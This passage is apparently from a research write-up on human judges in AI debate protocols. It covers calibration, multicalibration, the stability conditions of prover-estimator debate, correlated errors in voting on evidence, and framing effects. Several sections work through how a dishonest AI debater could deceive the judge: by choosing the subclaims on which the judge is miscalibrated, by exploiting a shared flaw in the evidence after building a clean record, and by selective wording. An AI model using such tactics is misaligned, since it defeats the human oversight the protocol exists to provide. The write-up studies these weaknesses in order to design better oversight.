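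If they had to say yes or no, each would be right about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, does tell them apart. A lower score is better. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe how Murphy, a meteorologist, split the score into three terms:

Brier score = t(1 − t) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − tₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(tₖ − t)².

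Here N is the number of subclaims and t is the share of them that are true. At confidence level k, the judge gives probability pₖ to nₖ subclaims, and a share tₖ of those are true. The first term is the uncertainty in the subclaims, which no judge can change. The second measures miscalibration, though it is usually called "reliability". The third, resolution, improves the judge's score when the share of true subclaims differs between confidence levels.

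| Judge | Uncertainty | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Eli | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Fay | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

Dana is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't show which subclaims to doubt. Fay knows as much as Eli but is overconfident. Once experimenters have seen her results on questions with known answers, they can correct for this by reading her 100% as 90% and her 70% as 50%. A correction like this can't make Dana's answers more informative.

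Gopalan and Hu explain that calibration is useful because someone who has to act on a probability alone can treat a calibrated one as the true probability. Suppose an operator loses 1 unit by rechecking a verdict and 20 by missing an error, so that rechecking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. An operator who trusts Fay never rechecks her 100% verdicts and loses an average of 2 units on each, twice the loss from rechecking.

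The most popular measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between pₖ and tₖ. Gopalan and Hu point out that it can jump when predictions change only slightly, such as from 60% to 59.999%. A judge who answers on a fine slider may never use the same value twice, which leaves one subclaim at each level and makes the measured gap meaningless. Offering judges a few fixed levels avoids most of this problem.

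### What signal detection adds

When judges answer yes or no, their accuracy depends partly on how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell true from false. It measures the ability by

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true subclaims that the judge accepts, F is the share of false ones that the judge accepts, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true subclaims and 16% of false ones has a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of about 2. So does a judge who accepts 93% of true ones and 31% of false ones. The more lenient judge would let an honest debater win more often, which helps completeness, but would accept nearly twice as many falsehoods, which hurts soundness.

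Meta-d′ applies the same idea to confidence. It measures how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, expressed as the d′ an ideal judge would need for their confidence to do this equally well. If meta-d′ equals d′, the judge's confidence uses all the information behind their answers. A much lower meta-d′ means the judge often can't tell which of their answers are right. Meta-d′ can't detect overconfidence, because relabelling the confidence levels doesn't change it, but it does show whether the judge's confidence contains enough information to make recalibration worthwhile.

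Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, argue that guessing distorts common measures of how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, especially for people who do badly on the task. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, but has low confidence in those correct answers. A judge could therefore score worse on these measures for hard leaf questions than for easy ones only because they guessed more.

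### When debate depends on the judge's confidence

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives all the probabilities, and the human gives only a yes or no at the end. For practical experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit uncertainty estimates from the AI debaters. The judge's calibration starts to matter if the people running the debate use the judge's stated confidence.

The judge's probability might replace the yes or no in the last round, so that a prover that answers "too low" gets a reward equal to the judge's probability minus the estimator's. Suppose 80% of subclaims of some kind are true and the estimator gives each one 80%, but the judge habitually gives them 90%. The prover would then get a reward of 0.1 every time it answered "too low", and training would push the estimator to predict the judge's overconfident probabilities instead of how often the subclaims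 are true.

Weighting votes by confidence can also give the wrong result when judges are overconfident. For independent judges who are equally likely to err in either direction, the best weight for a vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the judge is right. A judge who claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.6 and outvotes three judges who claim to be 80% sure, with a weight of about 1.4 each. If the first judge is actually right 90% of the time, the proper weight is 2.2 and the other three should outvote the first.

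Operators may also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to discard. In the human debates at New York University, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, so a strict threshold may let through many more errors than the operator expects.

### How well people do on general knowledge

Most of the psychological evidence comes from questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. People choose an answer and then say how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most studies of this kind. Across 16 experiments that two of them ran, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Accuracy and confidence rose together, with a correlation of 0.91, so people noticed when a set of questions was harder but adjusted their confidence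 too little.

On some tasks, people's more confident answers were no more likely to be correct than their less confident ones. This was true when people judged whether European or Asian children had drawn certain sketches, and when they predicted from charts whether stocks would rise or fall. They got 53% of the sketch questions and 47% of the stock questions right.

Graduate students in psychology were no better calibrated on questions about psychology than on general knowledge questions. They answered 50 of each and got 76% right on both sets. This suggests that experts are better judges because they know more answers, not because they are better at recognizing what they don't know, though one group of students is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

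People are also too certain when they estimate quantities. If they give a range they think is 98% likely to contain the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Moore and Healy call this overprecision, to distinguish it from overestimating one's own performance and from ranking oneself too high among others. Judges could make the same error on a leaf question about how much memory a program will need.

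How often people are right when they say they are certain varies widely between settings. In a college exam that the review describes, students put all their probability on one of four options in 77% of their answers, and 98.7% of those answers were right. In a study of stock market predictions, participants expressed complete certainty in 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and 12 of those 40 were correct. An operator who relied on the exam's figure would greatly overestimate the accuracy of the certain stock forecasts.

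### The dispute over hard and easy questions

Researchers have repeatedly found that people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, switching from one to the other at about 75% correct. Much of this hard-easy effect may be a statistical artefact, so it may not reliably predict whether judges will be overconfident or underconfident on leaf questions of known difficulty.

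Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge takes several 20-question tests and is 80% confident in every answer. On one test, she is unlucky and gets 14 right, so the test looks hard and she looks ten points overconfident. On another, she gets 18 right, so the test looks easy and she looks ten points underconfident. Luck in her scores therefore makes apparent overconfidence rise with apparent difficulty.

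Merkle (2009), *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that almost any judge will show the hard-easy effect across tests, even one who is perfectly calibrated on every question. In the model, the effect appears whenever the variance of the random error in stated confidence is below the average of t(1 − t), where t is the true chance that an answer is right. If those chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the limit is 0.167. Estimates of the variance from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03, so researchers can't learn anything about how a judge thinks from finding the effect.

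The effect also appears across large sets of questions with very different accuracy, where luck can't explain it, but the limits of the confidence scale explain some of it. A judge who knows nothing about a two-choice question should say 50% and can't say less, so any error in reporting counts as overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the effect almost disappeared once they controlled for the ends of the scale and for the link between accuracy and measured overconfidence. They concluded that these studies gave very little support to the idea that people process information in a biased way.

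They also found a difference between questions that represented a whole subject and questions that experimenters had picked, and difficulty alone did not explain it. Experimenters may pick too many misleading questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who reasons sensibly from the fame of Irish potatoes will confidently choose Ireland, but the correct answer is Bolivia.

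If Juslin and colleagues are right, people's confidence is ordinarily better calibrated than is commonly believed. That offers little reassurance about debate, because a trained debater also has a strong incentive to pick misleading questions. Researchers disagree about why people seem overconfident on such questions, but none deny that their confidence is too high there.

### Weather forecasters and training

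Weather forecasters show that good calibration is possible. In more than 16,800 forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, the stated probability of rain in the next forecast period differed from the actual frequency by an average of three percentage points. For the third period ahead, the average difference was five points. These forecasters answered the same kind of question day after day and soon learned whether it had rained.

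Even so, their results depended on the definition of "precipitation". In data from Hartford, Connecticut, six-hour forecasts were too high if the term excluded traces of less than a hundredth of an inch, and twelve-hour forecasts were too low if it included them. An ambiguous term in a subclaim could likewise make a calibrated judge look miscalibrated, or hide a real error.

Feedback can improve calibration in the laboratory. In a 1958 experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen participants saw their calibration results after each of five sessions. Thirteen of them improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 48%. Among six participants who saw no results, the gap grew by 36%.

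Teaching judges the subject may improve their calibration as much as teaching them about their confidence. Oskamp (1962) asked students to use the results of a personality test to tell psychiatric patients from other hospital patients. One group received feedback on calibration and lowered its average confidence from 78% to 74%, while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Another group learned a few rules for reading the test results. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with no change in confidence, and its calibration improved slightly more than the first group's.

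It is less clear that the benefit of training carries over to new tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training generalized modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so people who run debates might gain more by selecting judges than by training them.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Subclaims in one argument often depend on one another. If ten subclaims rest on the same dataset and are either all true or all false, a sensible judge might give each of them 90%, but the share that turns out true will be 100% or zero. An experimenter should therefore test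 calibration on subclaims pooled from many unrelated arguments rather than within one argument.

Training also requires many questions with known answers. In simulations that Lichtenstein and colleagues report, a judge who says 80% when 70% is right, and 20% when 35% is right, can look perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test up to half the time. Feedback from such a short test might lead an overconfident judge to give even more extreme probabilities.

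### From whole questions to subclaims

Good calibration on whole questions doesn't imply good calibration on subclaims, because the errors can cancel. Suppose a claim needs two independent steps and each is true 80% of the time, so 64% of such claims are true. A judge with long experience of these claims may correctly assign 64% to the whole claim but 90% to each step. A judge can also be right about each step but wrong about the whole, if they multiply the probabilities of steps that tend to fail together.

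Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) attributed overconfidence partly to people looking for reasons to support their chosen answer and neglecting reasons against it. In a free-form debate, the opponent supplies the reasons against, but in prover-estimator debate the estimator supplies only a number, so a judge answering a leaf question may have to think of objections alone.

Measuring judges' confidence in who won a debate can't replace measuring their confidence in the leaves, the subclaims that aren't broken down further. An experimenter needs leaves from real decompositions, the judge's probability that each one is true, and a way to establish whether it is true without relying on the judge.

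### A calibrated judge who is always wrong

A judge who is perfectly calibrated on a set of subclaims can still be miscalibrated on the ones a debater chooses to present. Suppose a judge gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 subclaims, and 900 of them are true. The judge is perfectly calibrated, because calibration is measured over all 1,000. But if a dishonest debater can tell which 100 are false and presents only those, the judge will be 90% confident in each and wrong every time. Discarding verdicts with less than 90% confidence wouldn't remove any of these errors.

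A debater can make the judge overconfident even with imperfect knowledge. Suppose it recognizes 60 of the 100 false subclaims and mistakes 45 of the 900 true ones for false. If it draws only on these 105, the judge will still say 90%, but only 43% of the subclaims will be true. A debater with no idea which subclaims are false would present a false one 10% of the time, as the judge's confidence implies. The judge's overconfidence depends on how much the debater can tell about a subclaim's truth beyond what the judge's rating already reflects.

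### Calibration within groups

A stronger property would protect against this kind of selection. Let c(x) be 1 if subclaim x belongs to some group and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration within that group requires

E[y | p(x) = v, c(x) = 1] = v.

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration for every group in a large collection. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated over all patients but not over the few with a certain medical history. Human judgment can have the same defect. In an experiment by Clarke (1960), people listened to words through noise and rated their confidence in what they had heard. All five listeners looked well calibrated when he averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about easy ones. A debater who could choose the words could exploit this overconfidence by choosing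 hard ones.

A debater would gain nothing by choosing among subclaims if the judge were calibrated within every group of subclaims the debater could pick out. But a judge who assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 false subclaims is not calibrated within those 100, so calibration within other groups protects the judge only if the debater can't pick out those 100.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes this dependence on the observer precise. A predictor has outcome indistinguishability if every test in a given family gives nearly the same result on real outcomes as on outcomes drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. Suppose each individual's outcome is already fixed, half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, and no observer with limited computing power can guess which is which better than by chance. A predictor that gives everyone 50% is then wrong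 about each individual, but no such observer can distinguish outcomes drawn from its predictions from the real ones. Dwork and colleagues show that when the tests also have access to the predictions, outcome indistinguishability is essentially the same as multicalibration, with the tests corresponding to the groups.

The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate uses a close relative of this property. Let g(x) give the correct answers to the subclaims of x, let h(x) be the estimator's probabilities for the possible combinations of answers, and let z be one combination. For every test f in the family, which takes values between −1 and 1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that

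| E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from g(x) − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z from h(x) | < δ.

The prover's way of choosing a subclaim and calling its probability too high or too low is one such test. If the estimator passes it, the prover can expect to gain at most about 2δ in any round by looking for mistakes in the probabilities, as if the debater in the example couldn't tell the 100 false subclaims from the 900 true ones.

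The proof that such an estimator exists starts by giving equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever a test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference, and it repeats this until no test succeeds. The resulting estimator is a circuit that can query the prover at each gate. Its size grows with 2²ᑫ/δ², where q is the number of subclaims in a round. The proof keeps q small because 2²ᑫ is about a million for just ten subclaims. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, since each adjustment needs the correct answers, so training has to find a good estimator by other means.

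No comparable process adjusts the human judge, whose habits stay roughly fixed while the debaters train, and the "correct" answers in the proof are the judge's own. If the judge says yes to all 1,000 subclaims, an estimator that predicts the judge well will assign nearly 100% to each, including the 100 that are false. The prover then can't exploit the estimator, but the judge's errors remain in the verdicts.

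An experimenter could still use the test to look for hidden groups of subclaims on which judges are miscalibrated. Judges would first give probabilities for many subclaims with known answers. An auditor, either a person or an AI model, would then see each subclaim, the judge's probability, and either the real outcome or one drawn at random with that probability. If the auditor can tell real outcomes from random ones on subclaims it hasn't seen before, it has found a pattern in the judge's errors that a debater could use. If it can't, a debater who knows more than the auditor might still find one.

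## When a small error in a subclaim changes the whole verdict

Even well-selected and well-trained human judges will be slightly wrong about some subclaims. The harm depends on the argument. A claim that most studies support a drug can still be true if a few of the studies are bad, whereas one wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate each have a condition that limits how much small errors about subclaims can change the overall verdict. Both conditions are properties of the argument, but experiments on people can show whether the errors that threaten the argument tend to happen together.

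### The Lipschitz condition

In doubly-efficient debate, written instructions M consult the human oracle O, which answers yes to each question with a fixed probability. Compare O with any other oracle O′, and let Δ be the largest difference between their probabilities of saying yes to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call M K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

|P[M(O, x) = 1] − P[M(O′, x) = 1]| < KΔ.

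K limits how much the instructions can magnify an error. To show why this matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarizing a yes-or-no survey. The average, which is the share of yes answers, hardly moves if a few answers are recorded wrongly. The XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people said yes and 0 otherwise, flips if a single answer is recorded wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people answer, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yes answers moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the XOR is correct only about 57% of the time.

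Any procedure with T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K on the order of T, so the condition alone doesn't rule out any procedure. The size of K matters because the number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K². For example, if a claim is true only when all 20 of its subclaims are true, and everyone would say yes to each subclaim, then its K is 20 and it needs 400 times as many answers as an argument with a K of 1. The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below √T, so a procedure with a million steps needs a K well below 1,000.

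### Stability in prover-estimator debate

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate used a condition called (ε, ρ)-stability. Let pᵢ be the true probability of subclaim i given the answers to the earlier subclaims, and let qᵢ be a slightly different probability. A decomposition with combining rule f is (ε, ρ)-stable if, whenever every qᵢ is within ε of pᵢ,

|P[f = 1 under q] − P[f = 1 under p]| < ρε.

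With ρ = ½, the error in the main claim is at most half the error in its subclaims. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say informally that if the estimator believes each subclaim with 90% probability, it should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

Many ordinary arguments fail this test badly. Suppose a software update is safe to release only if 20 subclaims about it are all true, and they are. If the estimator lowers the probability of each subclaim from 1 to 0.98, the probability that the update is safe falls to 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. That is a shift of 0.33, but ρ = ½ allows only 0.01.

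The July 2026 version replaced this definition. The new one starts from the correct answers to the subclaims and assumes each is replaced by a wrong one with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the verdict then flips with probability at most ρε, whether the errors occur separately or together. The 20-subclaim argument has a ρ of 20, because if the errors never coincide, the verdict flips 20 times as often as any one subclaim is wrong. Any rule whose answer can change has a ρ of at least 1.

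Arguments that need every step are therefore no longer excluded, but they can require many debates. The training signal shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of the debate. If a claim requires all its subclaims at every level, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and detecting the signal takes about as many debates as there are leaves, so debate is no more efficient than checking every leaf. A debater arguing that the update is unsafe has a much easier task, because one false subclaim is enough to make the case and the corresponding ρ is 1.

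### Why honest debaters need stability

Prover-estimator debate rewards the prover in stages, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ with each stage. In the shortest version, which has one decomposition, the prover first earns 1/ρ² if the estimator agrees about the whole claim. The second reward has stakes of 1/ρ and depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit its probability for the whole claim. The last stage has stakes of 1, and the human's answer to one subclaim decides whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

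Suppose all 20 subclaims about the update are true, but the people running the debate have set the rewards for a ρ of 4. An honest estimator agrees that the update is safe and loses 0.0625. A dishonest estimator says it is unsafe because exactly one of the 20 subclaims is false, with no way of telling which, and gives each a 95% probability. These probabilities are consistent, so it loses nothing in the first two stages. In the last stage, the prover picks any subclaim, says 95% is too low, and earns 0.05 when the human judges the subclaim true. The estimator loses less by lying than by telling the truth, so training would teach it to reject a true claim.

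Using the correct ρ of 20 to set the rewards removes this incentive. The estimator then loses only 1/400 (0.0025) by being honest, but still loses 0.05 by lying. However, an honest prover is guaranteed only 0.0025 for being right, and a twentieth of that if the debate has another level.

Now suppose the update is unsafe, and neither debater can tell which of the 20 subclaims is false. The estimator can give the same probabilities as before, this time honestly. A prover that says 95% is too low gains 0.05 nineteen times out of twenty and loses 0.95 the other time, so it averages zero. It can't gain from the fragility of its argument, because the estimator's small doubt about each subclaim already accounts for the hidden flaw. Soundness therefore doesn't depend on stability, and people can use the protocol without knowing whether an argument is stable, as long as they accept that some true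 claims will lose.

Soundness requires the estimator to know roughly what the prover knows. If only the prover knew which subclaim was false, it could say that the 95% estimate was too high and earn 0.95. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. He expected a stronger prover to find arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

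### Whether real arguments are stable

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, responded to the protocol in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. She also thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from her original account.

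Under the 2026 definition, her point about accumulating errors becomes a point about the resources required, but long chains of steps require so many that this makes little practical difference.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, wondered whether the result deserved more weight, since it leaves obfuscated arguments as a threat only to completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen them that way. She said a judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones. Her reply is fair, but the theorem does better than ignoring them all, because an honest prover with a stable argument can still win.

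How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters have stable arguments. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could determine whether debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw, as they would in a primality proof but not in the factoring example.

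Irving agreed with her and wanted more experiments with human participants, because he thought most of the later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. Only the debaters can see the proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

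### Making an argument sturdier by voting

If an argument is fragile, an honest debater can try to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and settle it by majority vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving take this idea from von Neumann's work on error correction. They report a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its base claims have enough independent evidence.

Suppose each of the 20 subclaims about the update rests on five pieces of evidence, and each piece is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. A majority fails only if at least three of its five pieces are wrong, which has probability

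10(0.02)³(0.98)² + 5(0.02)⁴(0.98) + (0.02)⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

The chance that at least one of the 20 majorities fails is about 0.0016, well within the 0.01 that ρ = ½ allows. Voting also helps in doubly-efficient debate, where it lowers K from 20 to about 3.6 and so cuts the number of human answers needed by a factor of about 30.

This works under a condition called s-supportedness. Roughly, every question at the bottom of the argument must come with s separate questions that have the same true answer, and a human must be likely to answer each one correctly whatever they answered to the others. The number of separate questions required grows quickly with depth, because each majority needs its own evidence down to the bottom level. With majorities of five at each of three levels, every bottom question needs 5³, or 125, separate questions.

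The prover must also be able to answer the questions itself. Irving points out that without this requirement, one could always rewrite a problem algebraically to produce plenty of independent evidence, which would make stability trivial to achieve.

Voting also makes safety depend on a condition that previously affected only usefulness. An unstable argument does no harm beyond making a true claim lose. But when a majority of the evidence stands in for the subclaim, that majority has to be right. If all five pieces of evidence come from the same faulty dataset, the judge may find nothing wrong with any of them and accept a false subclaim. The estimator has no incentive to point out the problem, because it is rewarded for predicting the judge.

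As the protocol's inventors warned, asking the judge more questions can't establish that the evidence is independent.

### When pieces of evidence fail together

The benefit of voting disappears quickly if errors are correlated. In each row of the table below, a single piece of evidence is wrong 2% of the time. In the last two rows, half of those errors come from a shared misconception and the rest are independent.

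| Evidence for the 20 subclaims | Chance that at least one subclaim fails |
|---|---|
| One piece each | 33% |
| Five independent pieces each | 0.16% |
| Five pieces each, with a separate misconception for each subclaim that flips all five 1% of the time | 18% |
| Five pieces each, with one misconception that flips all 100 pieces 1% of the time | 1% |

An experimenter who checked pieces of evidence one at a time would find the same 2% error rate in every case. The combining rule determines whether it is worse for subclaims to fail together or separately. When the claim needs every subclaim, as here, separate misconceptions cause more wrong verdicts because there are 20 chances for an error. If the claim needed only a majority of the subclaims, separate misconceptions would almost never flip the verdict, but the single shared misconception would still flip it 1% of the time.

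*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post from 2026, works out how bad this can get in general. Let p be the error rate of each piece and c the correlation between the errors of any two pieces. The average of n pieces then varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this number stays below 1/c, so a correlation of just 0.01 makes any amount of evidence worth at most 100 independent pieces.

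Even that makes voting sound safer than it is. A majority of 100 independent pieces that are each wrong 2% of the time would practically never fail. With correlated errors, the worst case for a very large number of pieces comes from a standard inequality, named after Cantelli, that the post also uses:

P(majority wrong) ≤ cp(1 − p) / (cp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

For p = 0.02 and c = 0.01, this is about 0.085% for each subclaim, and more evidence wouldn't reduce it. For 20 subclaims, it adds up to as much as 1.7%, more than the 1% that ρ = ½ allows.

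With these values of p and c, a blind spot that makes all the evidence fail at once would defeat a majority only about 0.02% of the time. A flaw that affects just over half of the pieces does less damage each time, but it still flips the vote and can occur about four times as often. The post is therefore not quite right to describe the blind spot as the worst case for a given correlation.

The post formalizes a problem that the protocol's inventors had already raised, and its author doesn't dispute their theorem. The author also says they don't work on debate and had not had the analysis checked by anyone who does. The analysis applies only to the voting construction in the 2025 version. Parts of it need correcting, but the basic argument is sound, and the figures in the table don't depend on those parts.

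The 2026 definition of stability allows for correlated errors because it covers every way of distributing them. A dishonest estimator may therefore say that the errors come in groups of three, just enough to defeat a majority of five. The verdict on the update can then flip 33 times as often as any one piece of evidence is wrong, compared with 20 times for the original argument without voting. Adding evidence therefore makes the argument slightly less stable under this definition.

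Correlated errors can also come from the judge. In another comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined people who rate all negative-sounding claims as improbable and all positive-sounding ones as probable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could give all five pieces of evidence the tone it needs. Irving acknowledged that systematic bias of this kind can make the whole procedure unsafe even before debate is involved. Experimenters can directly measure how much wording changes people's verdicts.

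### What judges' answers can show about correlation

Guan and Hou had their AI judges repeat checks to reflect the stability requirement. But repetition reduces only random errors, and the argument remains as sensitive to a small error in a subclaim as before, because the rule for combining subclaims hasn't changed.

A test for correlated errors would use subclaims with known answers, each supported by several different pieces of evidence. Suppose judges assess two pieces for each of 1,000 subclaims and misjudge 2% of the pieces. If the errors are independent, judges should misjudge both pieces for 0.4 subclaims on average. With the misconceptions in the third row of the table, they would misjudge both for about ten, and the experiment would easily detect this correlation. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the expected number only from 0.4 to 0.6, and detecting it reliably would take around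 100,000 subclaims.

The correlation can be misleading by itself. If half the subclaims have a 4% error rate and the other half are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, the errors will have a correlation of about 0.02 even if they are independent within each subclaim. Voting works well against such errors. With five pieces per subclaim, the experimenter can instead count how often judges are wrong about three or more, since that makes the majority vote wrong.

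Giving each piece to a different judge would help locate the cause of joint errors. If the errors disappear when five people each assess one piece, they came from the habits of individual judges, and dividing the work would remedy them. If they remain, the judges share a misconception or the evidence shares a flaw, and adding judges won't help.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also ask whether judges who see three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent, which only human data can answer. An experimenter could write sets of evidence in which some pieces rely on the same dataset without saying so, and measure how often judges notice. Judges would need to be very good at this. If judges in the third row of the table noticed 90% of the shared misconceptions and the debate discarded the affected evidence, there would still be about a 2% chance that at least one subclaim fails,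 over ten times the chance with independent evidence. Judges might do better when an opponent can point out the common source, so the experiment should include a condition with an opponent.

The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on a majority vote when the resulting worst-case failure rate is too high. But prover-estimator debate collects only one human answer per debate, so its records contain no pairs of answers to compare. Auditors would have to return to finished debates and have people judge the evidence that the debate skipped. They would also need another way to find the right answers. The post also notes that a patient adversary could build a clean record before exploiting a shared flaw.

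Experimenters can estimate how often judges' errors coincide on questions with known answers. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, experimenters can observe only whether the judgments agree, so they can't tell whether five matching judgments are all correct or all result from the same mistake.

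## How much human verdicts move when an argument is reworded

A debater controls the wording of an argument as well as its content. Rewording sensitivity is the change in a judge's verdict when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. If the judge says yes to one wording with probability p and to the other with probability p′, the size of the change is

δ = |p′ − p|.

The protocol then faces an error of size δ about that subclaim. A stable argument, whose overall verdict barely moves when its subclaims are slightly off, is safe from rewording only while δ stays below some tolerance ε. The software update, for example, is safe only if 20 subclaims are all true. If a new wording lowers the chance that judges accept each true subclaim from 100% to 90%, and the errors are independent, judges accept all 20 only 12% of the time.

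AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, says it may be impossible to prove that oversight protocols are stable, and calls for experiments on how small perturbations affect them when people take part. Psychologists have already measured the effects of many small wording changes, but mostly on preferences rather than factual judgments.

### Two descriptions of the same choice

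In the best-known example, a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people imagined a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so the first programme meant that 400 people would die. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second group.

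Larger studies have found a smaller but reliable effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the problem to 6,271 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original study. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that, across more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain option when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses.

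The two descriptions may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in the first version and worse in the second. When he added the word "exactly", the gap between the groups fell from 32 points to 16, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about two and a half times as many people and reported on their blog, Data Colada, that the framing effect was strong even with "exactly".

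The descriptions also omit different outcomes. The first mentions only the 200 people who survive, and the second mentions only the 400 who die. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested the effect of these omissions on 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read complete descriptions of both options, and others read only the good or bad side of each.

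| What the description included | Chose the gamble (gain wording) | Chose the gamble (loss wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version, with half of the certain outcome missing | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good side of the certain option, bad side of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad side of the certain option, good side of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

When the descriptions were complete, wording alone moved choices by about ten points. That is less than half of the usual effect, but earlier, smaller studies of complete descriptions had mostly found no effect. Selective description moved choices far more. The share of people who chose the gamble ranged from 11% to 82%, although the options were the same and no description was false. In a free-form debate, an opponent can supply what a description leaves out, but in prover-estimator debate the prover alone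 supplies the last piece of evidence, so the judge may never see what was omitted.

Other changes in wording have had much larger or much smaller effects. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found an even larger difference when they repeated the question. But Kühberger reports that health and consumer messages are about equally persuasive whether they stress the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting.

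These questions don't have right answers the way a leaf question about a library function does, so the ten points may not apply to debate. Klein and colleagues found that the size of an effect depended heavily on which effect they were testing and hardly at all on who took part or where. If debate is similar, experimenters can probably be fairly flexible about whom they recruit as judges, but they need to test the kinds of rewording that debaters use.

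### When the conclusion sounds right

A debater can also exploit belief bias by wording a conclusion to fit what the judge already believes. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* gives two arguments with the same logical form. In the first, nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the second, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Neither conclusion follows. The first argument's premises allow cigarettes to be the only addictive things, for example, which would make its conclusion false. But people often accept the first argument, because its conclusion is believable, and usually reject the second, because its conclusion isn't.

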